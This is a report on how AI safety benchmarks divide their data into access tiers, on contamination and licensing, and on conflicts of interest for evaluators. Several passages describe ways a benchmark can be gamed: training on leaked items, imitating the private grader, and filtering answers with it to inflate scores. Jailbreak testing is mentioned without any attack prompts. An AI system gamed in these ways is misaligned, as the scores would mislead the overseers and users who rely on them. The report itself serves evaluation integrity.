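# Tiered access to AI safety benchmark data and evaluator conflicts of interest

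## What a safety benchmark contains and why parts of it are withheld

An AI safety benchmark is a standard test of how often an AI system does something unsafe, such as giving dangerous advice or producing hate speech. It consists of a fixed set of prompts and a method for scoring the system's answers, so that people can compare systems. Companies cite these scores when they release a model, and some benchmark makers offer them as evidence for regulatory decisions.

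Academic benchmark makers tend to publish the whole test. Others divide the material into tiers: a public tier that anyone may download, a research tier for approved researchers who accept certain conditions, and an enterprise tier for companies that sign a contract and often pay. Many also keep a held-out set of items that no developer (the company whose system takes the test) sees beforehand. Because companies often pay for the enterprise tier, the evaluator (the organisation that builds or runs the benchmark and reports the results) may be taking money from the companies it grades. Whether that matters depends partly on what the evaluator withholds and why.

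### One prompt, from item to score

An invented benchmark item might consist of the prompt "My smoke alarm chirps all night. Can I take the battery out and leave it out?" and a grading rule under which a response fails if it endorses leaving the alarm without power. The evaluator sends the prompt to the system, usually over the internet through the developer's interface, and stores the response. Suppose the system explains that the chirp means a flat battery and recommends replacing it that evening. A grader, which may be a person, a program or another language model, compares the response with the rule and records a pass. That pass, stored with the response, is an item-level result. If the system passes 912 of the benchmark's 1,000 items, the evaluator publishes a total of 91.2%, perhaps with a separate figure for each kind of hazard.

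Suppose the system had answered, "Take it out tonight and buy a new one tomorrow." Some raters would call that sensible, but others would fail it because the household would sleep one night without an alarm. Disagreements like this are common in safety testing. *Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with five people who build safety benchmarks. One, who worked on mental health, said that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what counted as harm. He had needed training sessions, group discussions and several rounds of labelling to get acceptable agreement. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks, and according to Li and colleagues, 94% of them disclosed uncertainty about their labels. A figure like 91.2% therefore depends on many small decisions about what is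 unsafe, and readers need to see at least some of them to judge how far to trust it.

### Content and design

*Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) divides a benchmark into content and design. Content is the prompts, the answer keys, the rule for matching a response to the key, and the method of adding up scores. Design is what the makers want the benchmark to measure and the evidence that it does so (validity evidence). The smoke-alarm question and its grading rule are content. The claim that 1,000 such questions reveal something about the advice people get at home is part of the design, as is any study that supports the claim.

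They recommend keeping the content private and publishing the design. Their preferred precedent is the SAT, the American college admissions test. The College Board keeps live questions confidential but publishes the test specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades.

Running the test also produces responses, item-level results and totals, which belong to neither category. An evaluator can release or withhold each part separately.

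| Part | In the smoke-alarm example | What outsiders can do with it | What release puts at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | The question about the battery | Judge whether the questions are realistic | Developers train on them; some contain hazardous detail |
| Answer keys and grading rules | "Fail if the response endorses leaving the alarm without power" | Dispute the standard | Developers train to the rule |
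| Grader | The person or model that applied the rule | Measure grading errors | Developers screen answers with it |
| Responses | The advice to fit a new battery | Regrade them | Some contain harmful text; many reveal the item |
| Item-level results | A pass on this item | Recompute totals and see where failures cluster | Little, while the item's text stays hidden |
| Totals | 91.2% | Compare systems | Almost nothing |
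| Validity evidence | A study comparing scores with advice in real use | Decide what the total means | Almost nothing, unless it reprints items |

Releasing the grader carries the least obvious risk. McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* that a developer who has the evaluator's grading model can build it into the product and filter out every answer it would mark as unsafe. The product would then score perfectly, but any unsafe answers the grader misses would still reach users.

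Whether to disclose the method for adding up scores is harder to decide. Truong and colleagues class the method as content, which they would keep private because developers can tune a system to a known formula. But they also list scoring methods among the design details that should be public. For a safety benchmark, disclosure looks better, because a buyer can't interpret the total without knowing whether one piece of bad household advice counts as much as one set of weapon instructions.

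### Contamination

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies, in a system's training data. It can happen without cheating, because developers train on text collected from the web, which includes public benchmarks. A system trained on the smoke-alarm item may answer it perfectly and still tell someone to unplug a carbon monoxide detector. Truong and colleagues cite an informal check in which GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, solved ten out of ten older problems from the programming site Codeforces and none of ten recent ones. The check covered only twenty problems and tested capability rather than safety, but the result is what one would expect from memorisation. Testing can also leak items, because every prompt an evaluator sends to a commercial system passes through the developer's servers, where the developer could log it.

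BenchRisk, a scoring scheme by McGregor and colleagues, is the most systematic attempt to assess how well benchmarks hold up against this. They read the public documentation of 26 popular benchmarks and listed 57 ways a benchmark could mislead its users, along with 196 countermeasures. Each failure gets a severity between 0 and 1, set by expert judgement, and a starting likelihood of 1. Countermeasures reduce the severity or the likelihood, and a benchmark earns points for the resulting drop in risk, which is severity times likelihood. For example, letting developers run a test as often as they like has a severity of 0.8. Restricting on-demand runs lowers the likelihood from 1 to 0.3, so the risk falls from 0.8 to 0.24 and the benchmark earns 0.56 points. The team totals the points in each of five dimensions and rescales each total to 100. One dimension, longevity, covers failures that make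 a benchmark less reliable over time.

Nearly all of the 26 benchmarks scored poorly on longevity. AILuminate, a safety benchmark with a private test set, scored 75. The private version of ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning, scored 52, and the public version scored 9. No other benchmark scored above 28, and six scored zero.

These numbers describe precautions, though, and are weak evidence of how long benchmarks last. BenchRisk awards longevity points for confidentiality, so confidential benchmarks score well largely because of how the scoring works. Some of its authors also worked on AILuminate, which they note in their results. Scoring also requires judgement. When five co-authors separately scored one benchmark, all five agreed on 117 of the 196 countermeasures. McGregor and colleagues tried a historical check on seven benchmarks that were at least a year old and had a human baseline.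 Scores on the private ARC-AGI barely rose between 2019 and mid-2024, while scores on the others rose faster. They say seven benchmarks are far too few for conclusions, and ARC-AGI may just have been harder.

A larger study does not confirm the idea and may count against it. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 text benchmarks for saturation, the point at which the best systems score so close together that noise could explain the differences. Its saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap. The index approaches 1 as the gap becomes small relative to its standard error. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were saturated. Older benchmarks were more likely to be saturated, and keeping the test set private made little difference.

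However, only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to justify dismissing secrecy. The count of 29 is also uncertain. When the team changed the weight given to test size, the ranking of benchmarks stayed largely the same, but fewer than a quarter remained in the same saturation band. A benchmark can also be saturated without being contaminated. For example, every leading system could really be giving good advice about smoke alarms, which would be a good result.

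Comparing scores on the public items with scores on new, unpublished items of the same kind and difficulty would provide better evidence. If the two scores differed for systems trained after the public items came out, but not for systems trained before, that would be a strong reason to keep answer keys and items still in use from developers. It would also be a direct argument against giving a paying developer early access, but it would not justify keeping items secret after the evaluator retires them.

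Evaluators have known for some time that a benchmark can be partly open. In 2024 MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academics, released a trial safety benchmark with all 43,090 of its prompts. In *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons*, Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) expected that later versions would not be fully open. They listed several options, which did not include selling access: withholding a random portion of the dataset, withholding certain types of prompt, delaying publication by a period such as six months, or setting conditions for retiring a dataset whose integrity has become doubtful.

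### Hazardous items

Vidgen and colleagues withheld the systems' responses from the same release for a different reason: an unsafe response might name a darknet site or help someone work out how to defeat a safety filter. They also kept specialist hazard terms out of the prompts so that they could publish the prompts, and conceded that this made them less effective as tests. MLCommons has since chosen differently for its test of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a system's safeguards). In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) withhold the exact attack prompts and keep the evidence for review by authorised auditors and trusted researchers.

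To justify a restriction on this ground, an evaluator would need specialists to confirm that the text contains a step, name or technique that a reader could act on and could not easily find elsewhere. It would also need to show that removing the dangerous detail would ruin the item. The smoke-alarm question fails that test, as would many prompts that ask for something harmful without supplying any of it. The evaluator has to judge each item separately, so this ground will rarely justify restricting a whole dataset.

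Payment does not make a benchmark item less dangerous. A company under contract may well be a safer recipient than an anonymous downloader, but that is because it has been vetted and stores the data securely, and a university group can meet both conditions.

### Paying for upkeep

Benchmarks go out of date even when none of their items leak. Li and colleagues describe "concept shift", in which the thing a benchmark measures changes while the dataset stays the same, as happens with hate speech when new slurs and coded phrases appear. They find no settled norms for when to revise or retire a benchmark, and no equivalent of software's version numbers and deprecation notices. Updating a benchmark also means writing replacement items and paying raters to review them. Interviewees often didn't know whether anyone used their benchmarks, and those in industry relied on internal tests for their own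 safety decisions. Five interviews can't establish how typical this is, but doubt about whether a benchmark is used could leave its upkeep unfunded.

Restricting access to a benchmark can create something to sell. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that a benchmark has no business value if developers saturate it at once, so many of AILuminate's protective measures are business imperatives. Because withholding the dataset protects both the measurement and the product, outsiders will find it hard to separate the two motives.

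An evaluator that says it needs the income from restricted access could support that claim by publishing what new items, raters and computing cost each year, what the restricted tier earns, and why grants or membership fees would not cover the difference. Even a proven shortfall would show only that the evaluator must charge for something. It could sell test runs or detailed reports without showing live items to any developer, though different ways of paying an evaluator carry different risks. To justify selling access to the items themselves on grounds of income, the evaluator would have to show that less sensitive sources of income would not cover its costs.

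### What counts as a conflict of interest

Truong and colleagues warn that evaluators who sell access or consulting may subtly shape a benchmark in favour of paying clients. This risk is a conflict of interest, a term with a fairly exact meaning in medicine, where the problem is older. The standard definition, from the political theorist Dennis Thompson's *Understanding financial conflicts of interest* (1993), is a set of conditions in which professional judgement about a primary interest tends to be unduly influenced by a secondary one. Spevick (2003), in *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research*, quotes it with the validity of research as an example of a primary interest and financial gain as an example of a secondary one. Both examples apply directly to evaluators.

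The Institute of Medicine, part of the US National Academies, revised the wording in 2009. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* defines a conflict as a set of circumstances that "creates a risk" of undue influence, whether or not anyone is actually influenced. The secondary interest is usually legitimate in itself and need not be financial. The wish for recognition also counts, but rules concentrate on finance mainly because money is easier to measure.

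Suppose the smoke-alarm evaluator gets a third of its income from one developer. It has a conflict of interest from the day it signs the contract, even if every grade it gives is correct. It would also be biased if it tended to pass that developer's borderline answers ("take it out tonight") while failing the same answers from rivals. The grader might not notice the bias, and proving it would require other people to regrade the responses without knowing whose they were. If an employee knowingly changed fails to passes, that would be misconduct. When a secondary interest has actually distorted a judgement, the National Academies treat that as "a different kind of offense", which calls for different procedures.

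Conflict-of-interest rules deal with circumstances rather than motives because outsiders can seldom establish motives, and because the people who rely on a result often can't check it before harm is done. The National Academies also treat conflicts as more or less severe. A conflict is more severe when the secondary interest is larger, the relationship is longer or closer, the person judging has more discretion, the stakes are higher, or more people are affected. It is less severe when someone independent reviews the decisions. When an evaluator withholds its items and responses, it has more discretion that nobody sees, and fewer people can review its grades. Withholding them can therefore make a conflict of interest worse, even when the risk of contamination fully justifies it.

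## How one dataset is divided into access tiers

Few evaluators offer public, research and enterprise tiers together, but four schemes have enough of these tiers to show how the division works. MLCommons runs two of them, AILuminate and a newer jailbreak benchmark. Vals AI, an evaluation company, runs the third, and the fourth is BioDisclose, an academic benchmark of biomedical hazards. Most of Vals AI's benchmarks measure capability rather than safety, but it is the clearest example of an evaluator licensing a dataset to companies.

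### AILuminate's four tests

AILuminate tests how chatbots respond to prompts in 12 hazard categories, such as violent crime, self-harm and invasion of privacy. Each item is one prompt, and the grader judges one reply. MLCommons had several suppliers write more than twice as many prompts as it needed, then split them into a practice set and a hidden official set, according to its *Robust Assessment Standard*. Each set has 12,000 prompts per language. *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, an MLCommons FAQ, adds that the two sets have no prompts in common and that a system should score about the same on both.

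MLCommons' *Technical Users*, a web page for engineers, lists four tests that use these sets. The demo test has 1,200 prompts that anyone can download under an open licence. Users run it on their own equipment and grade the responses with Llama Guard, Meta's free safety classifier. The offline practice test works the same way but uses all 12,000 practice prompts. MLCommons calls these prompts public, but it said when it released the demo that people have to request them.

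The online practice test also has 12,000 prompts, but MLCommons grades the responses with its own private grader, which combines the verdicts of several safety models. In the official test, MLCommons uses the same grader on responses to the 12,000 hidden prompts. MLCommons lets companies publish only the official results.

In the demo and practice tests, users can see how the grader classified each prompt. After an official test, they get only a report with an overall grade and a grade for each hazard, so a company that did badly on privacy can't find out which prompts it failed. If a company's official grade differs a lot from its practice grade, MLCommons offers to help work out why.

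The public sees the grades too. In the first English results, MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet "Very Good" and OpenAI's GPT-4o "Good", and linked to a longer report on each. For that launch, MLCommons picked systems of wide public interest and gave its sponsors the option to be included.

The demo is also much less precise than the official test. To earn "Excellent", a system must break the rules in fewer than 0.1% of its responses. (The other grades compare it with some of the safest openly available models of under 15 billion parameters.) A system that breaks the rules 0.2% of the time would average 24 violations on the official test, and its chance of staying below the limit of 12 would be well under 1%. On the demo it would average 2.4 violations, and about 31% of the time it would produce one or none and so appear to deserve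 "Excellent". These figures assume that violations are independent and that the grader makes no mistakes. Neither assumption is quite true, but the figures show why a company with a fairly safe system would want more than the free demo.

A different problem is that developers might be able to use the online practice test to imitate MLCommons' private grader. MLCommons doesn't share the grader's training data even with members, and insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025) reports that no system gets advance access to the grader or the evaluation prompts. But if the practice test shows item-level results, as MLCommons' answer about practice tests implies, a developer could collect the grader's verdicts on thousands of its own system's responses, train an imitation of the grader on them, and use it to screen answers. McGregor and colleagues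 raised the same risk about releasing a grader. How good the imitation would be is unknown.

### Which set the demo comes from

MLCommons describes the demo as a random 10% of the official test on its *Technical Users* page, but as 10% of the practice set in the frequently asked questions and the release announcement. Both sets have 12,000 prompts, so the demo's count of 1,200 fits either description. Anyone can download the demo, so if its prompts came from the official test, a tenth of that held-out set would be public.

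The demo prompts almost certainly come from the practice set. MLCommons says that the practice and official sets don't overlap, and the *Technical Users* page itself lists the official prompts as confidential, while anyone may copy the demo prompts from GitHub. PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source toolkit for testing AI systems, loads the demo from a file with "official" in its name, which may have led to the mistake on the page, though no source confirms this.

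The description of the online practice test has a similar problem. MLCommons says the test uses a random subset of about half of the full prompt set, but a random half of all 24,000 prompts would include about 6,000 official ones. The "half" is probably the practice set, since MLCommons lists the test's prompts under its practice licence and not as confidential. Correcting two sentences would fix both problems.

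### Versions and the 2026 refresh system

The latest version of the AILuminate safety benchmark known to be in use is 1.4, which Maple and colleagues used for their October 2026 paper on jailbreaks. Version 1.1 added French in February 2025, but MLCommons still described version 1.0 on its overview page in June 2026. Its descriptions of the four tests date from versions 1.0 and 1.1, so the prompt counts may have changed since. A Chinese edition is still at version 0.5, and MLCommons publishes that edition's scores without naming the systems.

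In April 2026 MLCommons announced the Continuous Prompt Stewardship System, which will replace prompts as they become less useful. MLCommons will track how each prompt performs, rather than follow a fixed schedule, and rotate in a reserve prompt when, for example, nearly every system passes the old one or its results start to duplicate those of another prompt.

The method draws on item response theory, which the makers of the SAT and medical licensing exams use. In a common version of the theory, the probability that a system passes an item is 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))), where θ is how safe the system is, b is how hard the item is, and a is how sharply the item separates safer systems from less safe ones. If a = 2 and b = 0, a system with θ = −1 passes 12% of the time and a system with θ = 1 passes 88%, so the item helps the evaluator tell the two systems apart. If the item were much easier,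 with b = −4, both systems would pass more than 99% of the time and the evaluator would learn almost nothing. MLCommons has promised a paper with its own criteria.

After each change, the system will recalculate how well the prompts cover the 12 hazards, the range of difficulty and the variety of language. The next batch will be designed to fill any gaps. Qualified people will review responses when the grader's judgment is uncertain. These cases could change scores considerably, since MLCommons cites a 2026 analysis by Messing in which disagreement between graders over particular items accounted for 44–61% of the variance in safety measurements.

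The plan affects who sees the held-out prompts. Contracted suppliers wrote the original ones, but MLCommons now wants staff, volunteers from member organisations, vetted members of the public and hired specialists to write them. Employees of AI companies already help to develop the benchmark. MLCommons will record who wrote each prompt, when and why, but it hasn't explained how it would stop a volunteer from telling their employer what is in the official test. The records would at least let MLCommons score a company without the prompts its employees wrote.

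MLCommons sends thousands of prompts requesting harmful material, which would normally set off a provider's abuse detection, so it makes agreements with providers that authorise the testing. These agreements are practical and probably unavoidable at this scale, but they could let a provider recognise which requests belong to the test, depending on how the two sides set up the channel.

MLCommons planned to build the first components during 2026. It hasn't said whether it will publish prompts after retiring them. Publishing them would let outsiders see official prompts, but MLCommons would first have to check that no close copies remained in use.

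### Vals AI's three sets

Vals AI tests models on work in fields such as finance, healthcare, mathematics and coding. It divides the items in most of its benchmarks into three sets. The public validation set is completely open and shows people what kind of question to expect. The private validation set is larger, and Vals AI licenses it to companies for internal testing. Vals AI never releases the test set, which it uses for all its published scores.

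In this report's terms, these are a public tier, an enterprise tier and a held-out set. Vals AI mentions no research tier, so an academic who wants more than the public sample would presumably need the same licence as a company.

Vals AI offers statistical proof that the private validation set correlates with its test suite. Given this correlation, a model that beats another on the licensed items will probably beat it on the test set as well, but a model's score on the licensed items may still differ from its published score. If every system scored exactly ten points higher on the validation set than on the test set, the correlation would be perfect and every company would overestimate its result by ten points. For AILuminate, MLCommons has balanced the two sets so that the scores themselves should match. Either relationship could fail to hold for a company that trains on the items it receives.

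Vals AI publishes accuracy, cost and response time, with standard errors for the scores and some description of the kinds of mistakes models make. It grades some tasks with strict accuracy checks and others with a language model that follows a rubric.

### The jailbreak benchmark's release policy

Maple and colleagues considered the prompts, the grader and the results of the MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0 separately, and decided how much of each to show the public and how much to show authorised reviewers. They treated every release as irreversible and judged each item by the worst harm it could realistically cause.

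For each system, the public gets an overall grade and a "resilience gap", which is the drop in the share of acceptable responses when the evaluator replaces plain prompts with jailbreaks. It also gets results for each hazard and each broad category of attack, but only pooled across all systems. Maple and colleagues publish the grader's rubric, the rules for what counts as a violation, the stages of the grading process and the measured error rates.

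Authorised reviewers can see which models make up the grader, the instructions and thresholds those models use, and how MLCommons combines their verdicts. MLCommons also keeps the attack prompts, responses, human labels and scoring records for these reviewers. Maple and colleagues give one example of such a review so far, in which a member organisation examined the attack implementations. It is fair to ask whether a member is independent enough to do such a review.

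Maple and colleagues withhold each system's results on individual hazards, mainly because they aren't accurate enough, though someone choosing a chatbot for a school might want to know how each one did on self-harm. A member organisation had suggested publishing such sensitive results only with margins of error, and MLCommons agreed, but it can't yet calculate adequate ones. The grader makes more errors than MLCommons' target allows, and it returns only a yes or a no, so a margin of error would reflect the choice of prompts but not the grader's mistakes.

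The sample is also small, with only 24 original prompts per hazard, so each prompt accounts for about four percentage points of a system's score on the plain versions. The many jailbreaks the team made from these prompts add much less information than the same number of new prompts would.

This reason for secrecy is temporary, because MLCommons says it will publish results for each system by hazard once it can attach proper margins of error. It expects to make an exception for weapons of mass harm, where the need for specialised knowledge holds attackers back, and will probably publish nothing more detailed than results pooled across systems. But it expects to release each system's results on child sexual exploitation in future, because child-safety experts advised that they would help the organisations that respond to such abuse.

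### What BioDisclose releases

In *BioDisclose*, Zhu, Liu and Gu (2026) measure how much technical detail language models give away when someone asks about biomedical misuse under a pretext. They wrote 480 prompts from 24 scenarios. A rule-based program grades each response at one of four levels: a refusal, general concepts, some usable detail, or a complete procedure.

They describe the release as a plan. Without restriction, they intend to provide:

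- the classification of risks and the definitions of the six domains it covers
- sanitised descriptions of the 24 scenarios, with redacted prompt templates
- identifiers and other metadata that aren't sensitive
- the grading scale and the instructions for human raters
- the code for the grader and the statistical analysis
- total results by system, by type of prompt and by domain
- some sanitised responses as illustrations

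The restricted material consists of the unredacted high-risk prompts, the operational details of each scenario and the full text of the most dangerous responses. Applicants must state their institution, purpose, intended use and data storage plans, and promise not to share the material. They may receive only the part their project needs. However, Zhu and colleagues require all users in their ethics statement to accept terms before getting the data, so "unrestricted" data may still come with conditions.

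How freely the team can share a response depends on its grade. The team can release refusals and general concepts after routine screening. Responses with usable detail may need redaction, and complete procedures stay out of the unrestricted release. Averaged over the five systems in the study, about 64% of the 2,400 responses are refusals or general concepts, 34% contain usable detail and 2% are complete procedures.

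The policy relies on correct grades. When Zhu and colleagues compared the program's grades with human labels on 250 responses, the program missed about 9% of the responses that people had placed in the top two levels. Routine screening would have to catch such responses before release. Zhu and colleagues can release the grades separately from the text, which would let other researchers recalculate the totals without reading anything hazardous.

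### Different items or different detail

| Scheme and tier | Items | Grader | Results released | Who gets in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate demo | 1,200 practice prompts | Llama Guard | Item-level results, to the user only | Anyone |
| AILuminate offline practice | 12,000 practice prompts | Llama Guard or another open grader | Item-level results, to the user only | People who ask MLCommons |
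| AILuminate online practice | 12,000 prompts, apparently the practice set | MLCommons' private grader | Probably item-level results, to the user only | Companies and others that arrange it with MLCommons |
| AILuminate official | 12,000 hidden prompts | MLCommons' private grader | Overall and hazard grades, which MLCommons can publish | Systems may enter; their developers don't get the items |
| Vals AI public validation | An open sample | Accuracy checks or a language model, depending on the task | None; published scores come from the test set | Anyone |
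| Vals AI private validation | A larger private set | As above | None; companies use it internally | Companies with a licence |
| Vals AI test | A hidden set | As above | Accuracy, cost, response time and standard errors | Nobody outside Vals AI |
| Jailbreak benchmark, public | No attack prompts | Rubric, rules and error rates | Overall grade and resilience gap for each system; pooled results by hazard | Anyone |
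| Jailbreak benchmark, authorised review | Full prompt and attack records | Component models, instructions and thresholds | Responses, labels and scores for each system | Approved auditors and researchers |
| BioDisclose, unrestricted (planned) | Sanitised scenarios and redacted templates | Full code and rubric | Totals, grades and sanitised responses | Anyone, perhaps after accepting terms |
| BioDisclose, controlled (planned) | Unredacted high-risk prompts | Same as the unrestricted release | Complete high-severity responses | Approved applicants |

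AILuminate and Vals AI put different items in each access tier. A developer with the practice or validation set sees questions similar to those on the real test, but not the test questions themselves. If AILuminate's practice set leaked, the official prompts would still be secret, though a system trained on the leaked prompts might do better on similar official ones.

The jailbreak benchmark and BioDisclose each have one set of items, and people with more access see that set in more detail. An approved BioDisclose user may receive the actual prompts used to produce the published scores. If that person leaked them, Zhu and colleagues would have no unused prompts to replace them, because their results used all 480.

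AILuminate's tiers partly overlap. Its demo set is a sample of the practice set, and its two practice tests appear to apply different graders to the same prompts. The official set is separate.

A developer preparing for a test needs only items similar to the real ones. An auditor checking a published score needs the actual items and responses, because a practice set can't show whether the grader misjudged an official response. None of AILuminate's four tests gives an auditor that material, but the jailbreak benchmark's authorised review can. However, a developer that joined such a review, as a paying client or a trusted researcher, would see the prompts the evaluator uses to score its system. The evaluator would then have to retire those prompts or stop treating that developer's later scores as results on unseen material.

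## What the licences and confidentiality agreements allow

Once a company or researcher has a copy of the benchmark items, the evaluator can control what they do with it mainly through legal terms. Copyright, contract and trademark each cover something different.

Copyright protects the text of the items. It binds everyone, so an evaluator can act against a stranger who reposts a leaked dataset. But it doesn't protect facts, such as "this system passed 912 of 1,000 items". It also has exceptions, such as fair use in the United States, and it is still disputed how far they permit training on copyrighted text. Prompts written by a language model may have no copyright in the United States, because US law requires a human author. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2025) found that language models had written all the prompts in 21 of the 102 open safety datasets released since 2023.

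A contract can include nearly any term the parties agree to, such as a ban on training on the benchmark items or publishing scores, but it binds only those parties. Someone who finds the items on a public website usually hasn't agreed to any contract.

Trademark law protects the benchmark's name. An evaluator can use it to stop a company from misleading buyers, for example by implying that the evaluator certified a score. Trademark law usually doesn't stop people from truthfully saying which test they ran.

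### From open licences to signed agreements

The table lists terms from loosest to tightest. Only the Creative Commons licences have standard wording, so the other rows describe common terms. Individual agreements differ.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Copying the items | Training on them | Publishing scores | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative Commons Attribution (CC BY) | Anyone who relies on the licence | Yes, with credit when sharing them | Yes | Yes | The licence ends, but fixing the breach within 30 days of discovering it restores it |
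| Non-commercial or research-only licence | Anyone who relies on the licence | For permitted purposes | For permitted purposes | Usually | Permission ends; Creative Commons versions have the same 30-day rule |
| Click-through terms | The person who accepts, and sometimes their employer | Usually no re-sharing | Often forbidden | Usually | The owner can cut off access or sue |
| Data-use agreement | The institution that signs | Within the approved project | Only if the project includes it | Usually, without the restricted text | The owner can end access and demand deletion |
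| Commercial licence | The company that signs | For internal use | Depends on the wording | Often not | The owner can end the contract and claim damages |
| NDA | The parties that sign | For the permitted purpose | Only if the purpose includes it | Often only with approval | The other party can claim damages or seek a court order |

Most open safety datasets have permissive licences. Röttger and colleagues reviewed 144 datasets released between June 2018 and December 2024. Of these, 58 (40%) used the MIT licence, a software licence that allows almost any use. Another 23 (16%) used Apache 2.0, which adds patent protections, and 43 (30%) used a variant of CC BY 4.0. Fifteen (10%) had a CC BY-NC licence, which prohibits commercial use. Two had custom licences and 15 had none. These counts add up to more than 144, so most of the CC BY-NC datasets must also be among the 43.

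The review included only datasets that anyone could download from GitHub or Hugging Face, so it can't show how common research and enterprise tiers are. Of the 144 datasets, 112 were intended for evaluation, but the MIT, Apache and CC BY licences all let developers train on the data, so they do little to prevent contamination.

When a dataset has no licence, its authors keep all their rights by default, so a cautious company would need to ask before copying it. The omission is often an oversight. When Röttger and colleagues contacted dataset authors who had not specified a licence, at least five added one.

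The Creative Commons non-commercial licence excludes uses primarily for commercial advantage or payment, whoever the user is. A company testing a chatbot before selling it is probably outside the licence, but a researcher at the same company writing an academic paper might be within it. "Research-only" has no standard meaning, so the evaluator has to say whether it includes research inside companies.

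Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, lets a dataset's owner put a form in front of the download. Users log in, share their contact details and accept the owner's terms. The owner can approve everyone automatically or review each request. According to Maple and colleagues, SORRY-Bench, a test of whether models refuse unsafe requests, restricts its dataset this way. Automatic approval keeps out ordinary web crawlers and records who downloaded the data, but nobody checks the applicants. An owner who later revokes someone's access can't retrieve a copy they have already downloaded.

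A data-use agreement is usually signed by the institution, so a university is responsible if a student leaks the data. The agreement also limits use of the data to a stated project. The controlled tier planned for BioDisclose would work in much the same way.

A commercial licence also requires payment and often limits the company to internal use. Vals AI, for example, licenses its private validation set for internal testing. Such wording can be disputed, because a company might fine-tune a model on half the items, test it on the other half and call all of it testing. An evaluator that wants to prevent this should explicitly forbid using the data for training, fine-tuning or building safety filters.

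Courts can award money or order a company to stop using the data, but neither remedy easily removes test items from a model that has already trained on them. An evaluator can also refuse to list the company's results. For MLCommons' 2024 trial benchmark, companies that made their systems available for testing agreed not to train directly on the prompts, and to retract their results if the prompts turned up in training data. *BetterBench* (2024), a set of quality criteria for benchmarks, quotes these rules and two possible sanctions, a public correction and a permanent ban from the benchmark. It recommends that benchmark makers write down such rules even if they can't enforce them, because written rules give them a basis for acting later.

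The same rules covered how companies described their results. According to Vidgen and colleagues, if a company changed a tested system, even by adding a new system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before the user's message), it had to present the changed system as untested. Results from retired versions of the benchmark had to carry a warning that they were obsolete.

### AILuminate's demo set

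AILuminate's testing software is under Apache 2.0, its demo prompts are under CC BY 4.0, and its practice prompts are under MLCommons' own AILuminate licence. The official prompts are confidential, and the AILuminate name is a trademark.

Under CC BY, a company that downloads the 1,200 demo prompts can copy them, translate them, train on them or sell a collection that includes them, as long as it gives credit when it shares them. When MLCommons released the set, it said only that it discouraged training on the data. Its FAQ asks people not to train on the practice set either, but the next answer says only that MLCommons "does not recommend" doing so. Neither statement clearly prohibits training, though the licence for the practice prompts may.

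Publishing the company's 1% would break a separate rule. Under MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines*, publishing any unofficial result is "strictly prohibited". The company can circulate the figure internally if it says that the result is unofficial and names the test, although MLCommons' example of an internal message names the offline practice test but omits the word "unofficial". If MLCommons has published an official grade, the company can quote it with the language, the benchmark's full name and version, the system's name, the retrieval date and a trademark notice.

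MLCommons would have trouble holding everyone to its ban on publishing demo results. Copyright would be little help, because CC BY sets no conditions on publishing scores and treats any other arrangement between the parties as separate. A company that broke the ban would therefore keep its right to use the prompts. A contract claim would be weak against someone who downloaded the prompts from GitHub without accepting the guidelines, but stronger against a company that accepted them when it signed up for a test.

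Trademark law gives MLCommons more recourse, since CC BY gives no permission to use trademarks. If the company advertised "only 1% unsafe on AILuminate", buyers could mistake the figure for an official result, and MLCommons would have a reasonable case. Its case would be weak against an academic who wrote, "We ran the 1,200 public demo prompts ourselves, and MLCommons did not check the results." The guidelines don't name a penalty.

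MLCommons states the rule more narrowly on its page for technical users, where it says companies can't publish online practice results "with MLCommons name and trademark". However, a table on the same page marks demo and practice results as not publishable at all. The narrower wording is closer to what trademark law can support.

MLCommons has a good reason to restrict these claims. The demo is too small to identify the safest systems reliably, and a company could run it several times and advertise the best result. But the ban also applies to a researcher who finds that a popular chatbot does badly. MLCommons could deal with the advertising problem by requiring a prominent "unofficial" label on public claims, as it already does on private ones. NIST, the US standards agency, has a similar rule for one of its AI challenges. Participants can publish their own results if they don't imply government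 endorsement, but they can't use rankings in advertising.

The guidelines also forbid comparing AILuminate results with those of any other benchmark. This rule might prevent misleading advertisements, but it would also rule out studies of whether AILuminate and another safety test give consistent results for the same systems. Buyers need such studies to interpret an AILuminate grade.

### When a developer can decline publication

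MLCommons' benchmarking policy also sets the conditions under which a developer can decline publication of an official result. When it announced the policy, MLCommons said it had tried to balance giving developers notice and a practice test with keeping its coverage of the systems on the market up to date.

Maple and colleagues give those conditions only for open-weight systems, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The developer of such a system could refuse only if its licence or terms of use prohibited benchmarking. All eight systems in the jailbreak benchmark were open-weight, and none of their developers refused. For benchmarks still in development, MLCommons focuses on open-weight models and does not name them in the report.

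Developers of closed systems have more practical power, whatever the policy allows, because evaluators have to reach the system through the developer's interface. Some also restrict publication in their terms of service. ConductAtlas, a website that records companies' terms, quotes a clause from the video-generation company Luma AI that restricts users who "publish benchmarks or performance information about the Services". *IBIB* (2026), a comparison of eleven commercial AI systems by employees of a rival vendor, warns that private order forms may override the public terms. Two customers of the same system could therefore have different rights to publish what they find.

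If developers can withdraw after seeing a practice score, those with bad scores have the most reason to do so, and the published table will make the market look safer than it is. Naming the systems that withdrew would at least show readers that results are missing. According to Maple and colleagues, the MLCommons policy also covers the naming of withheld systems.

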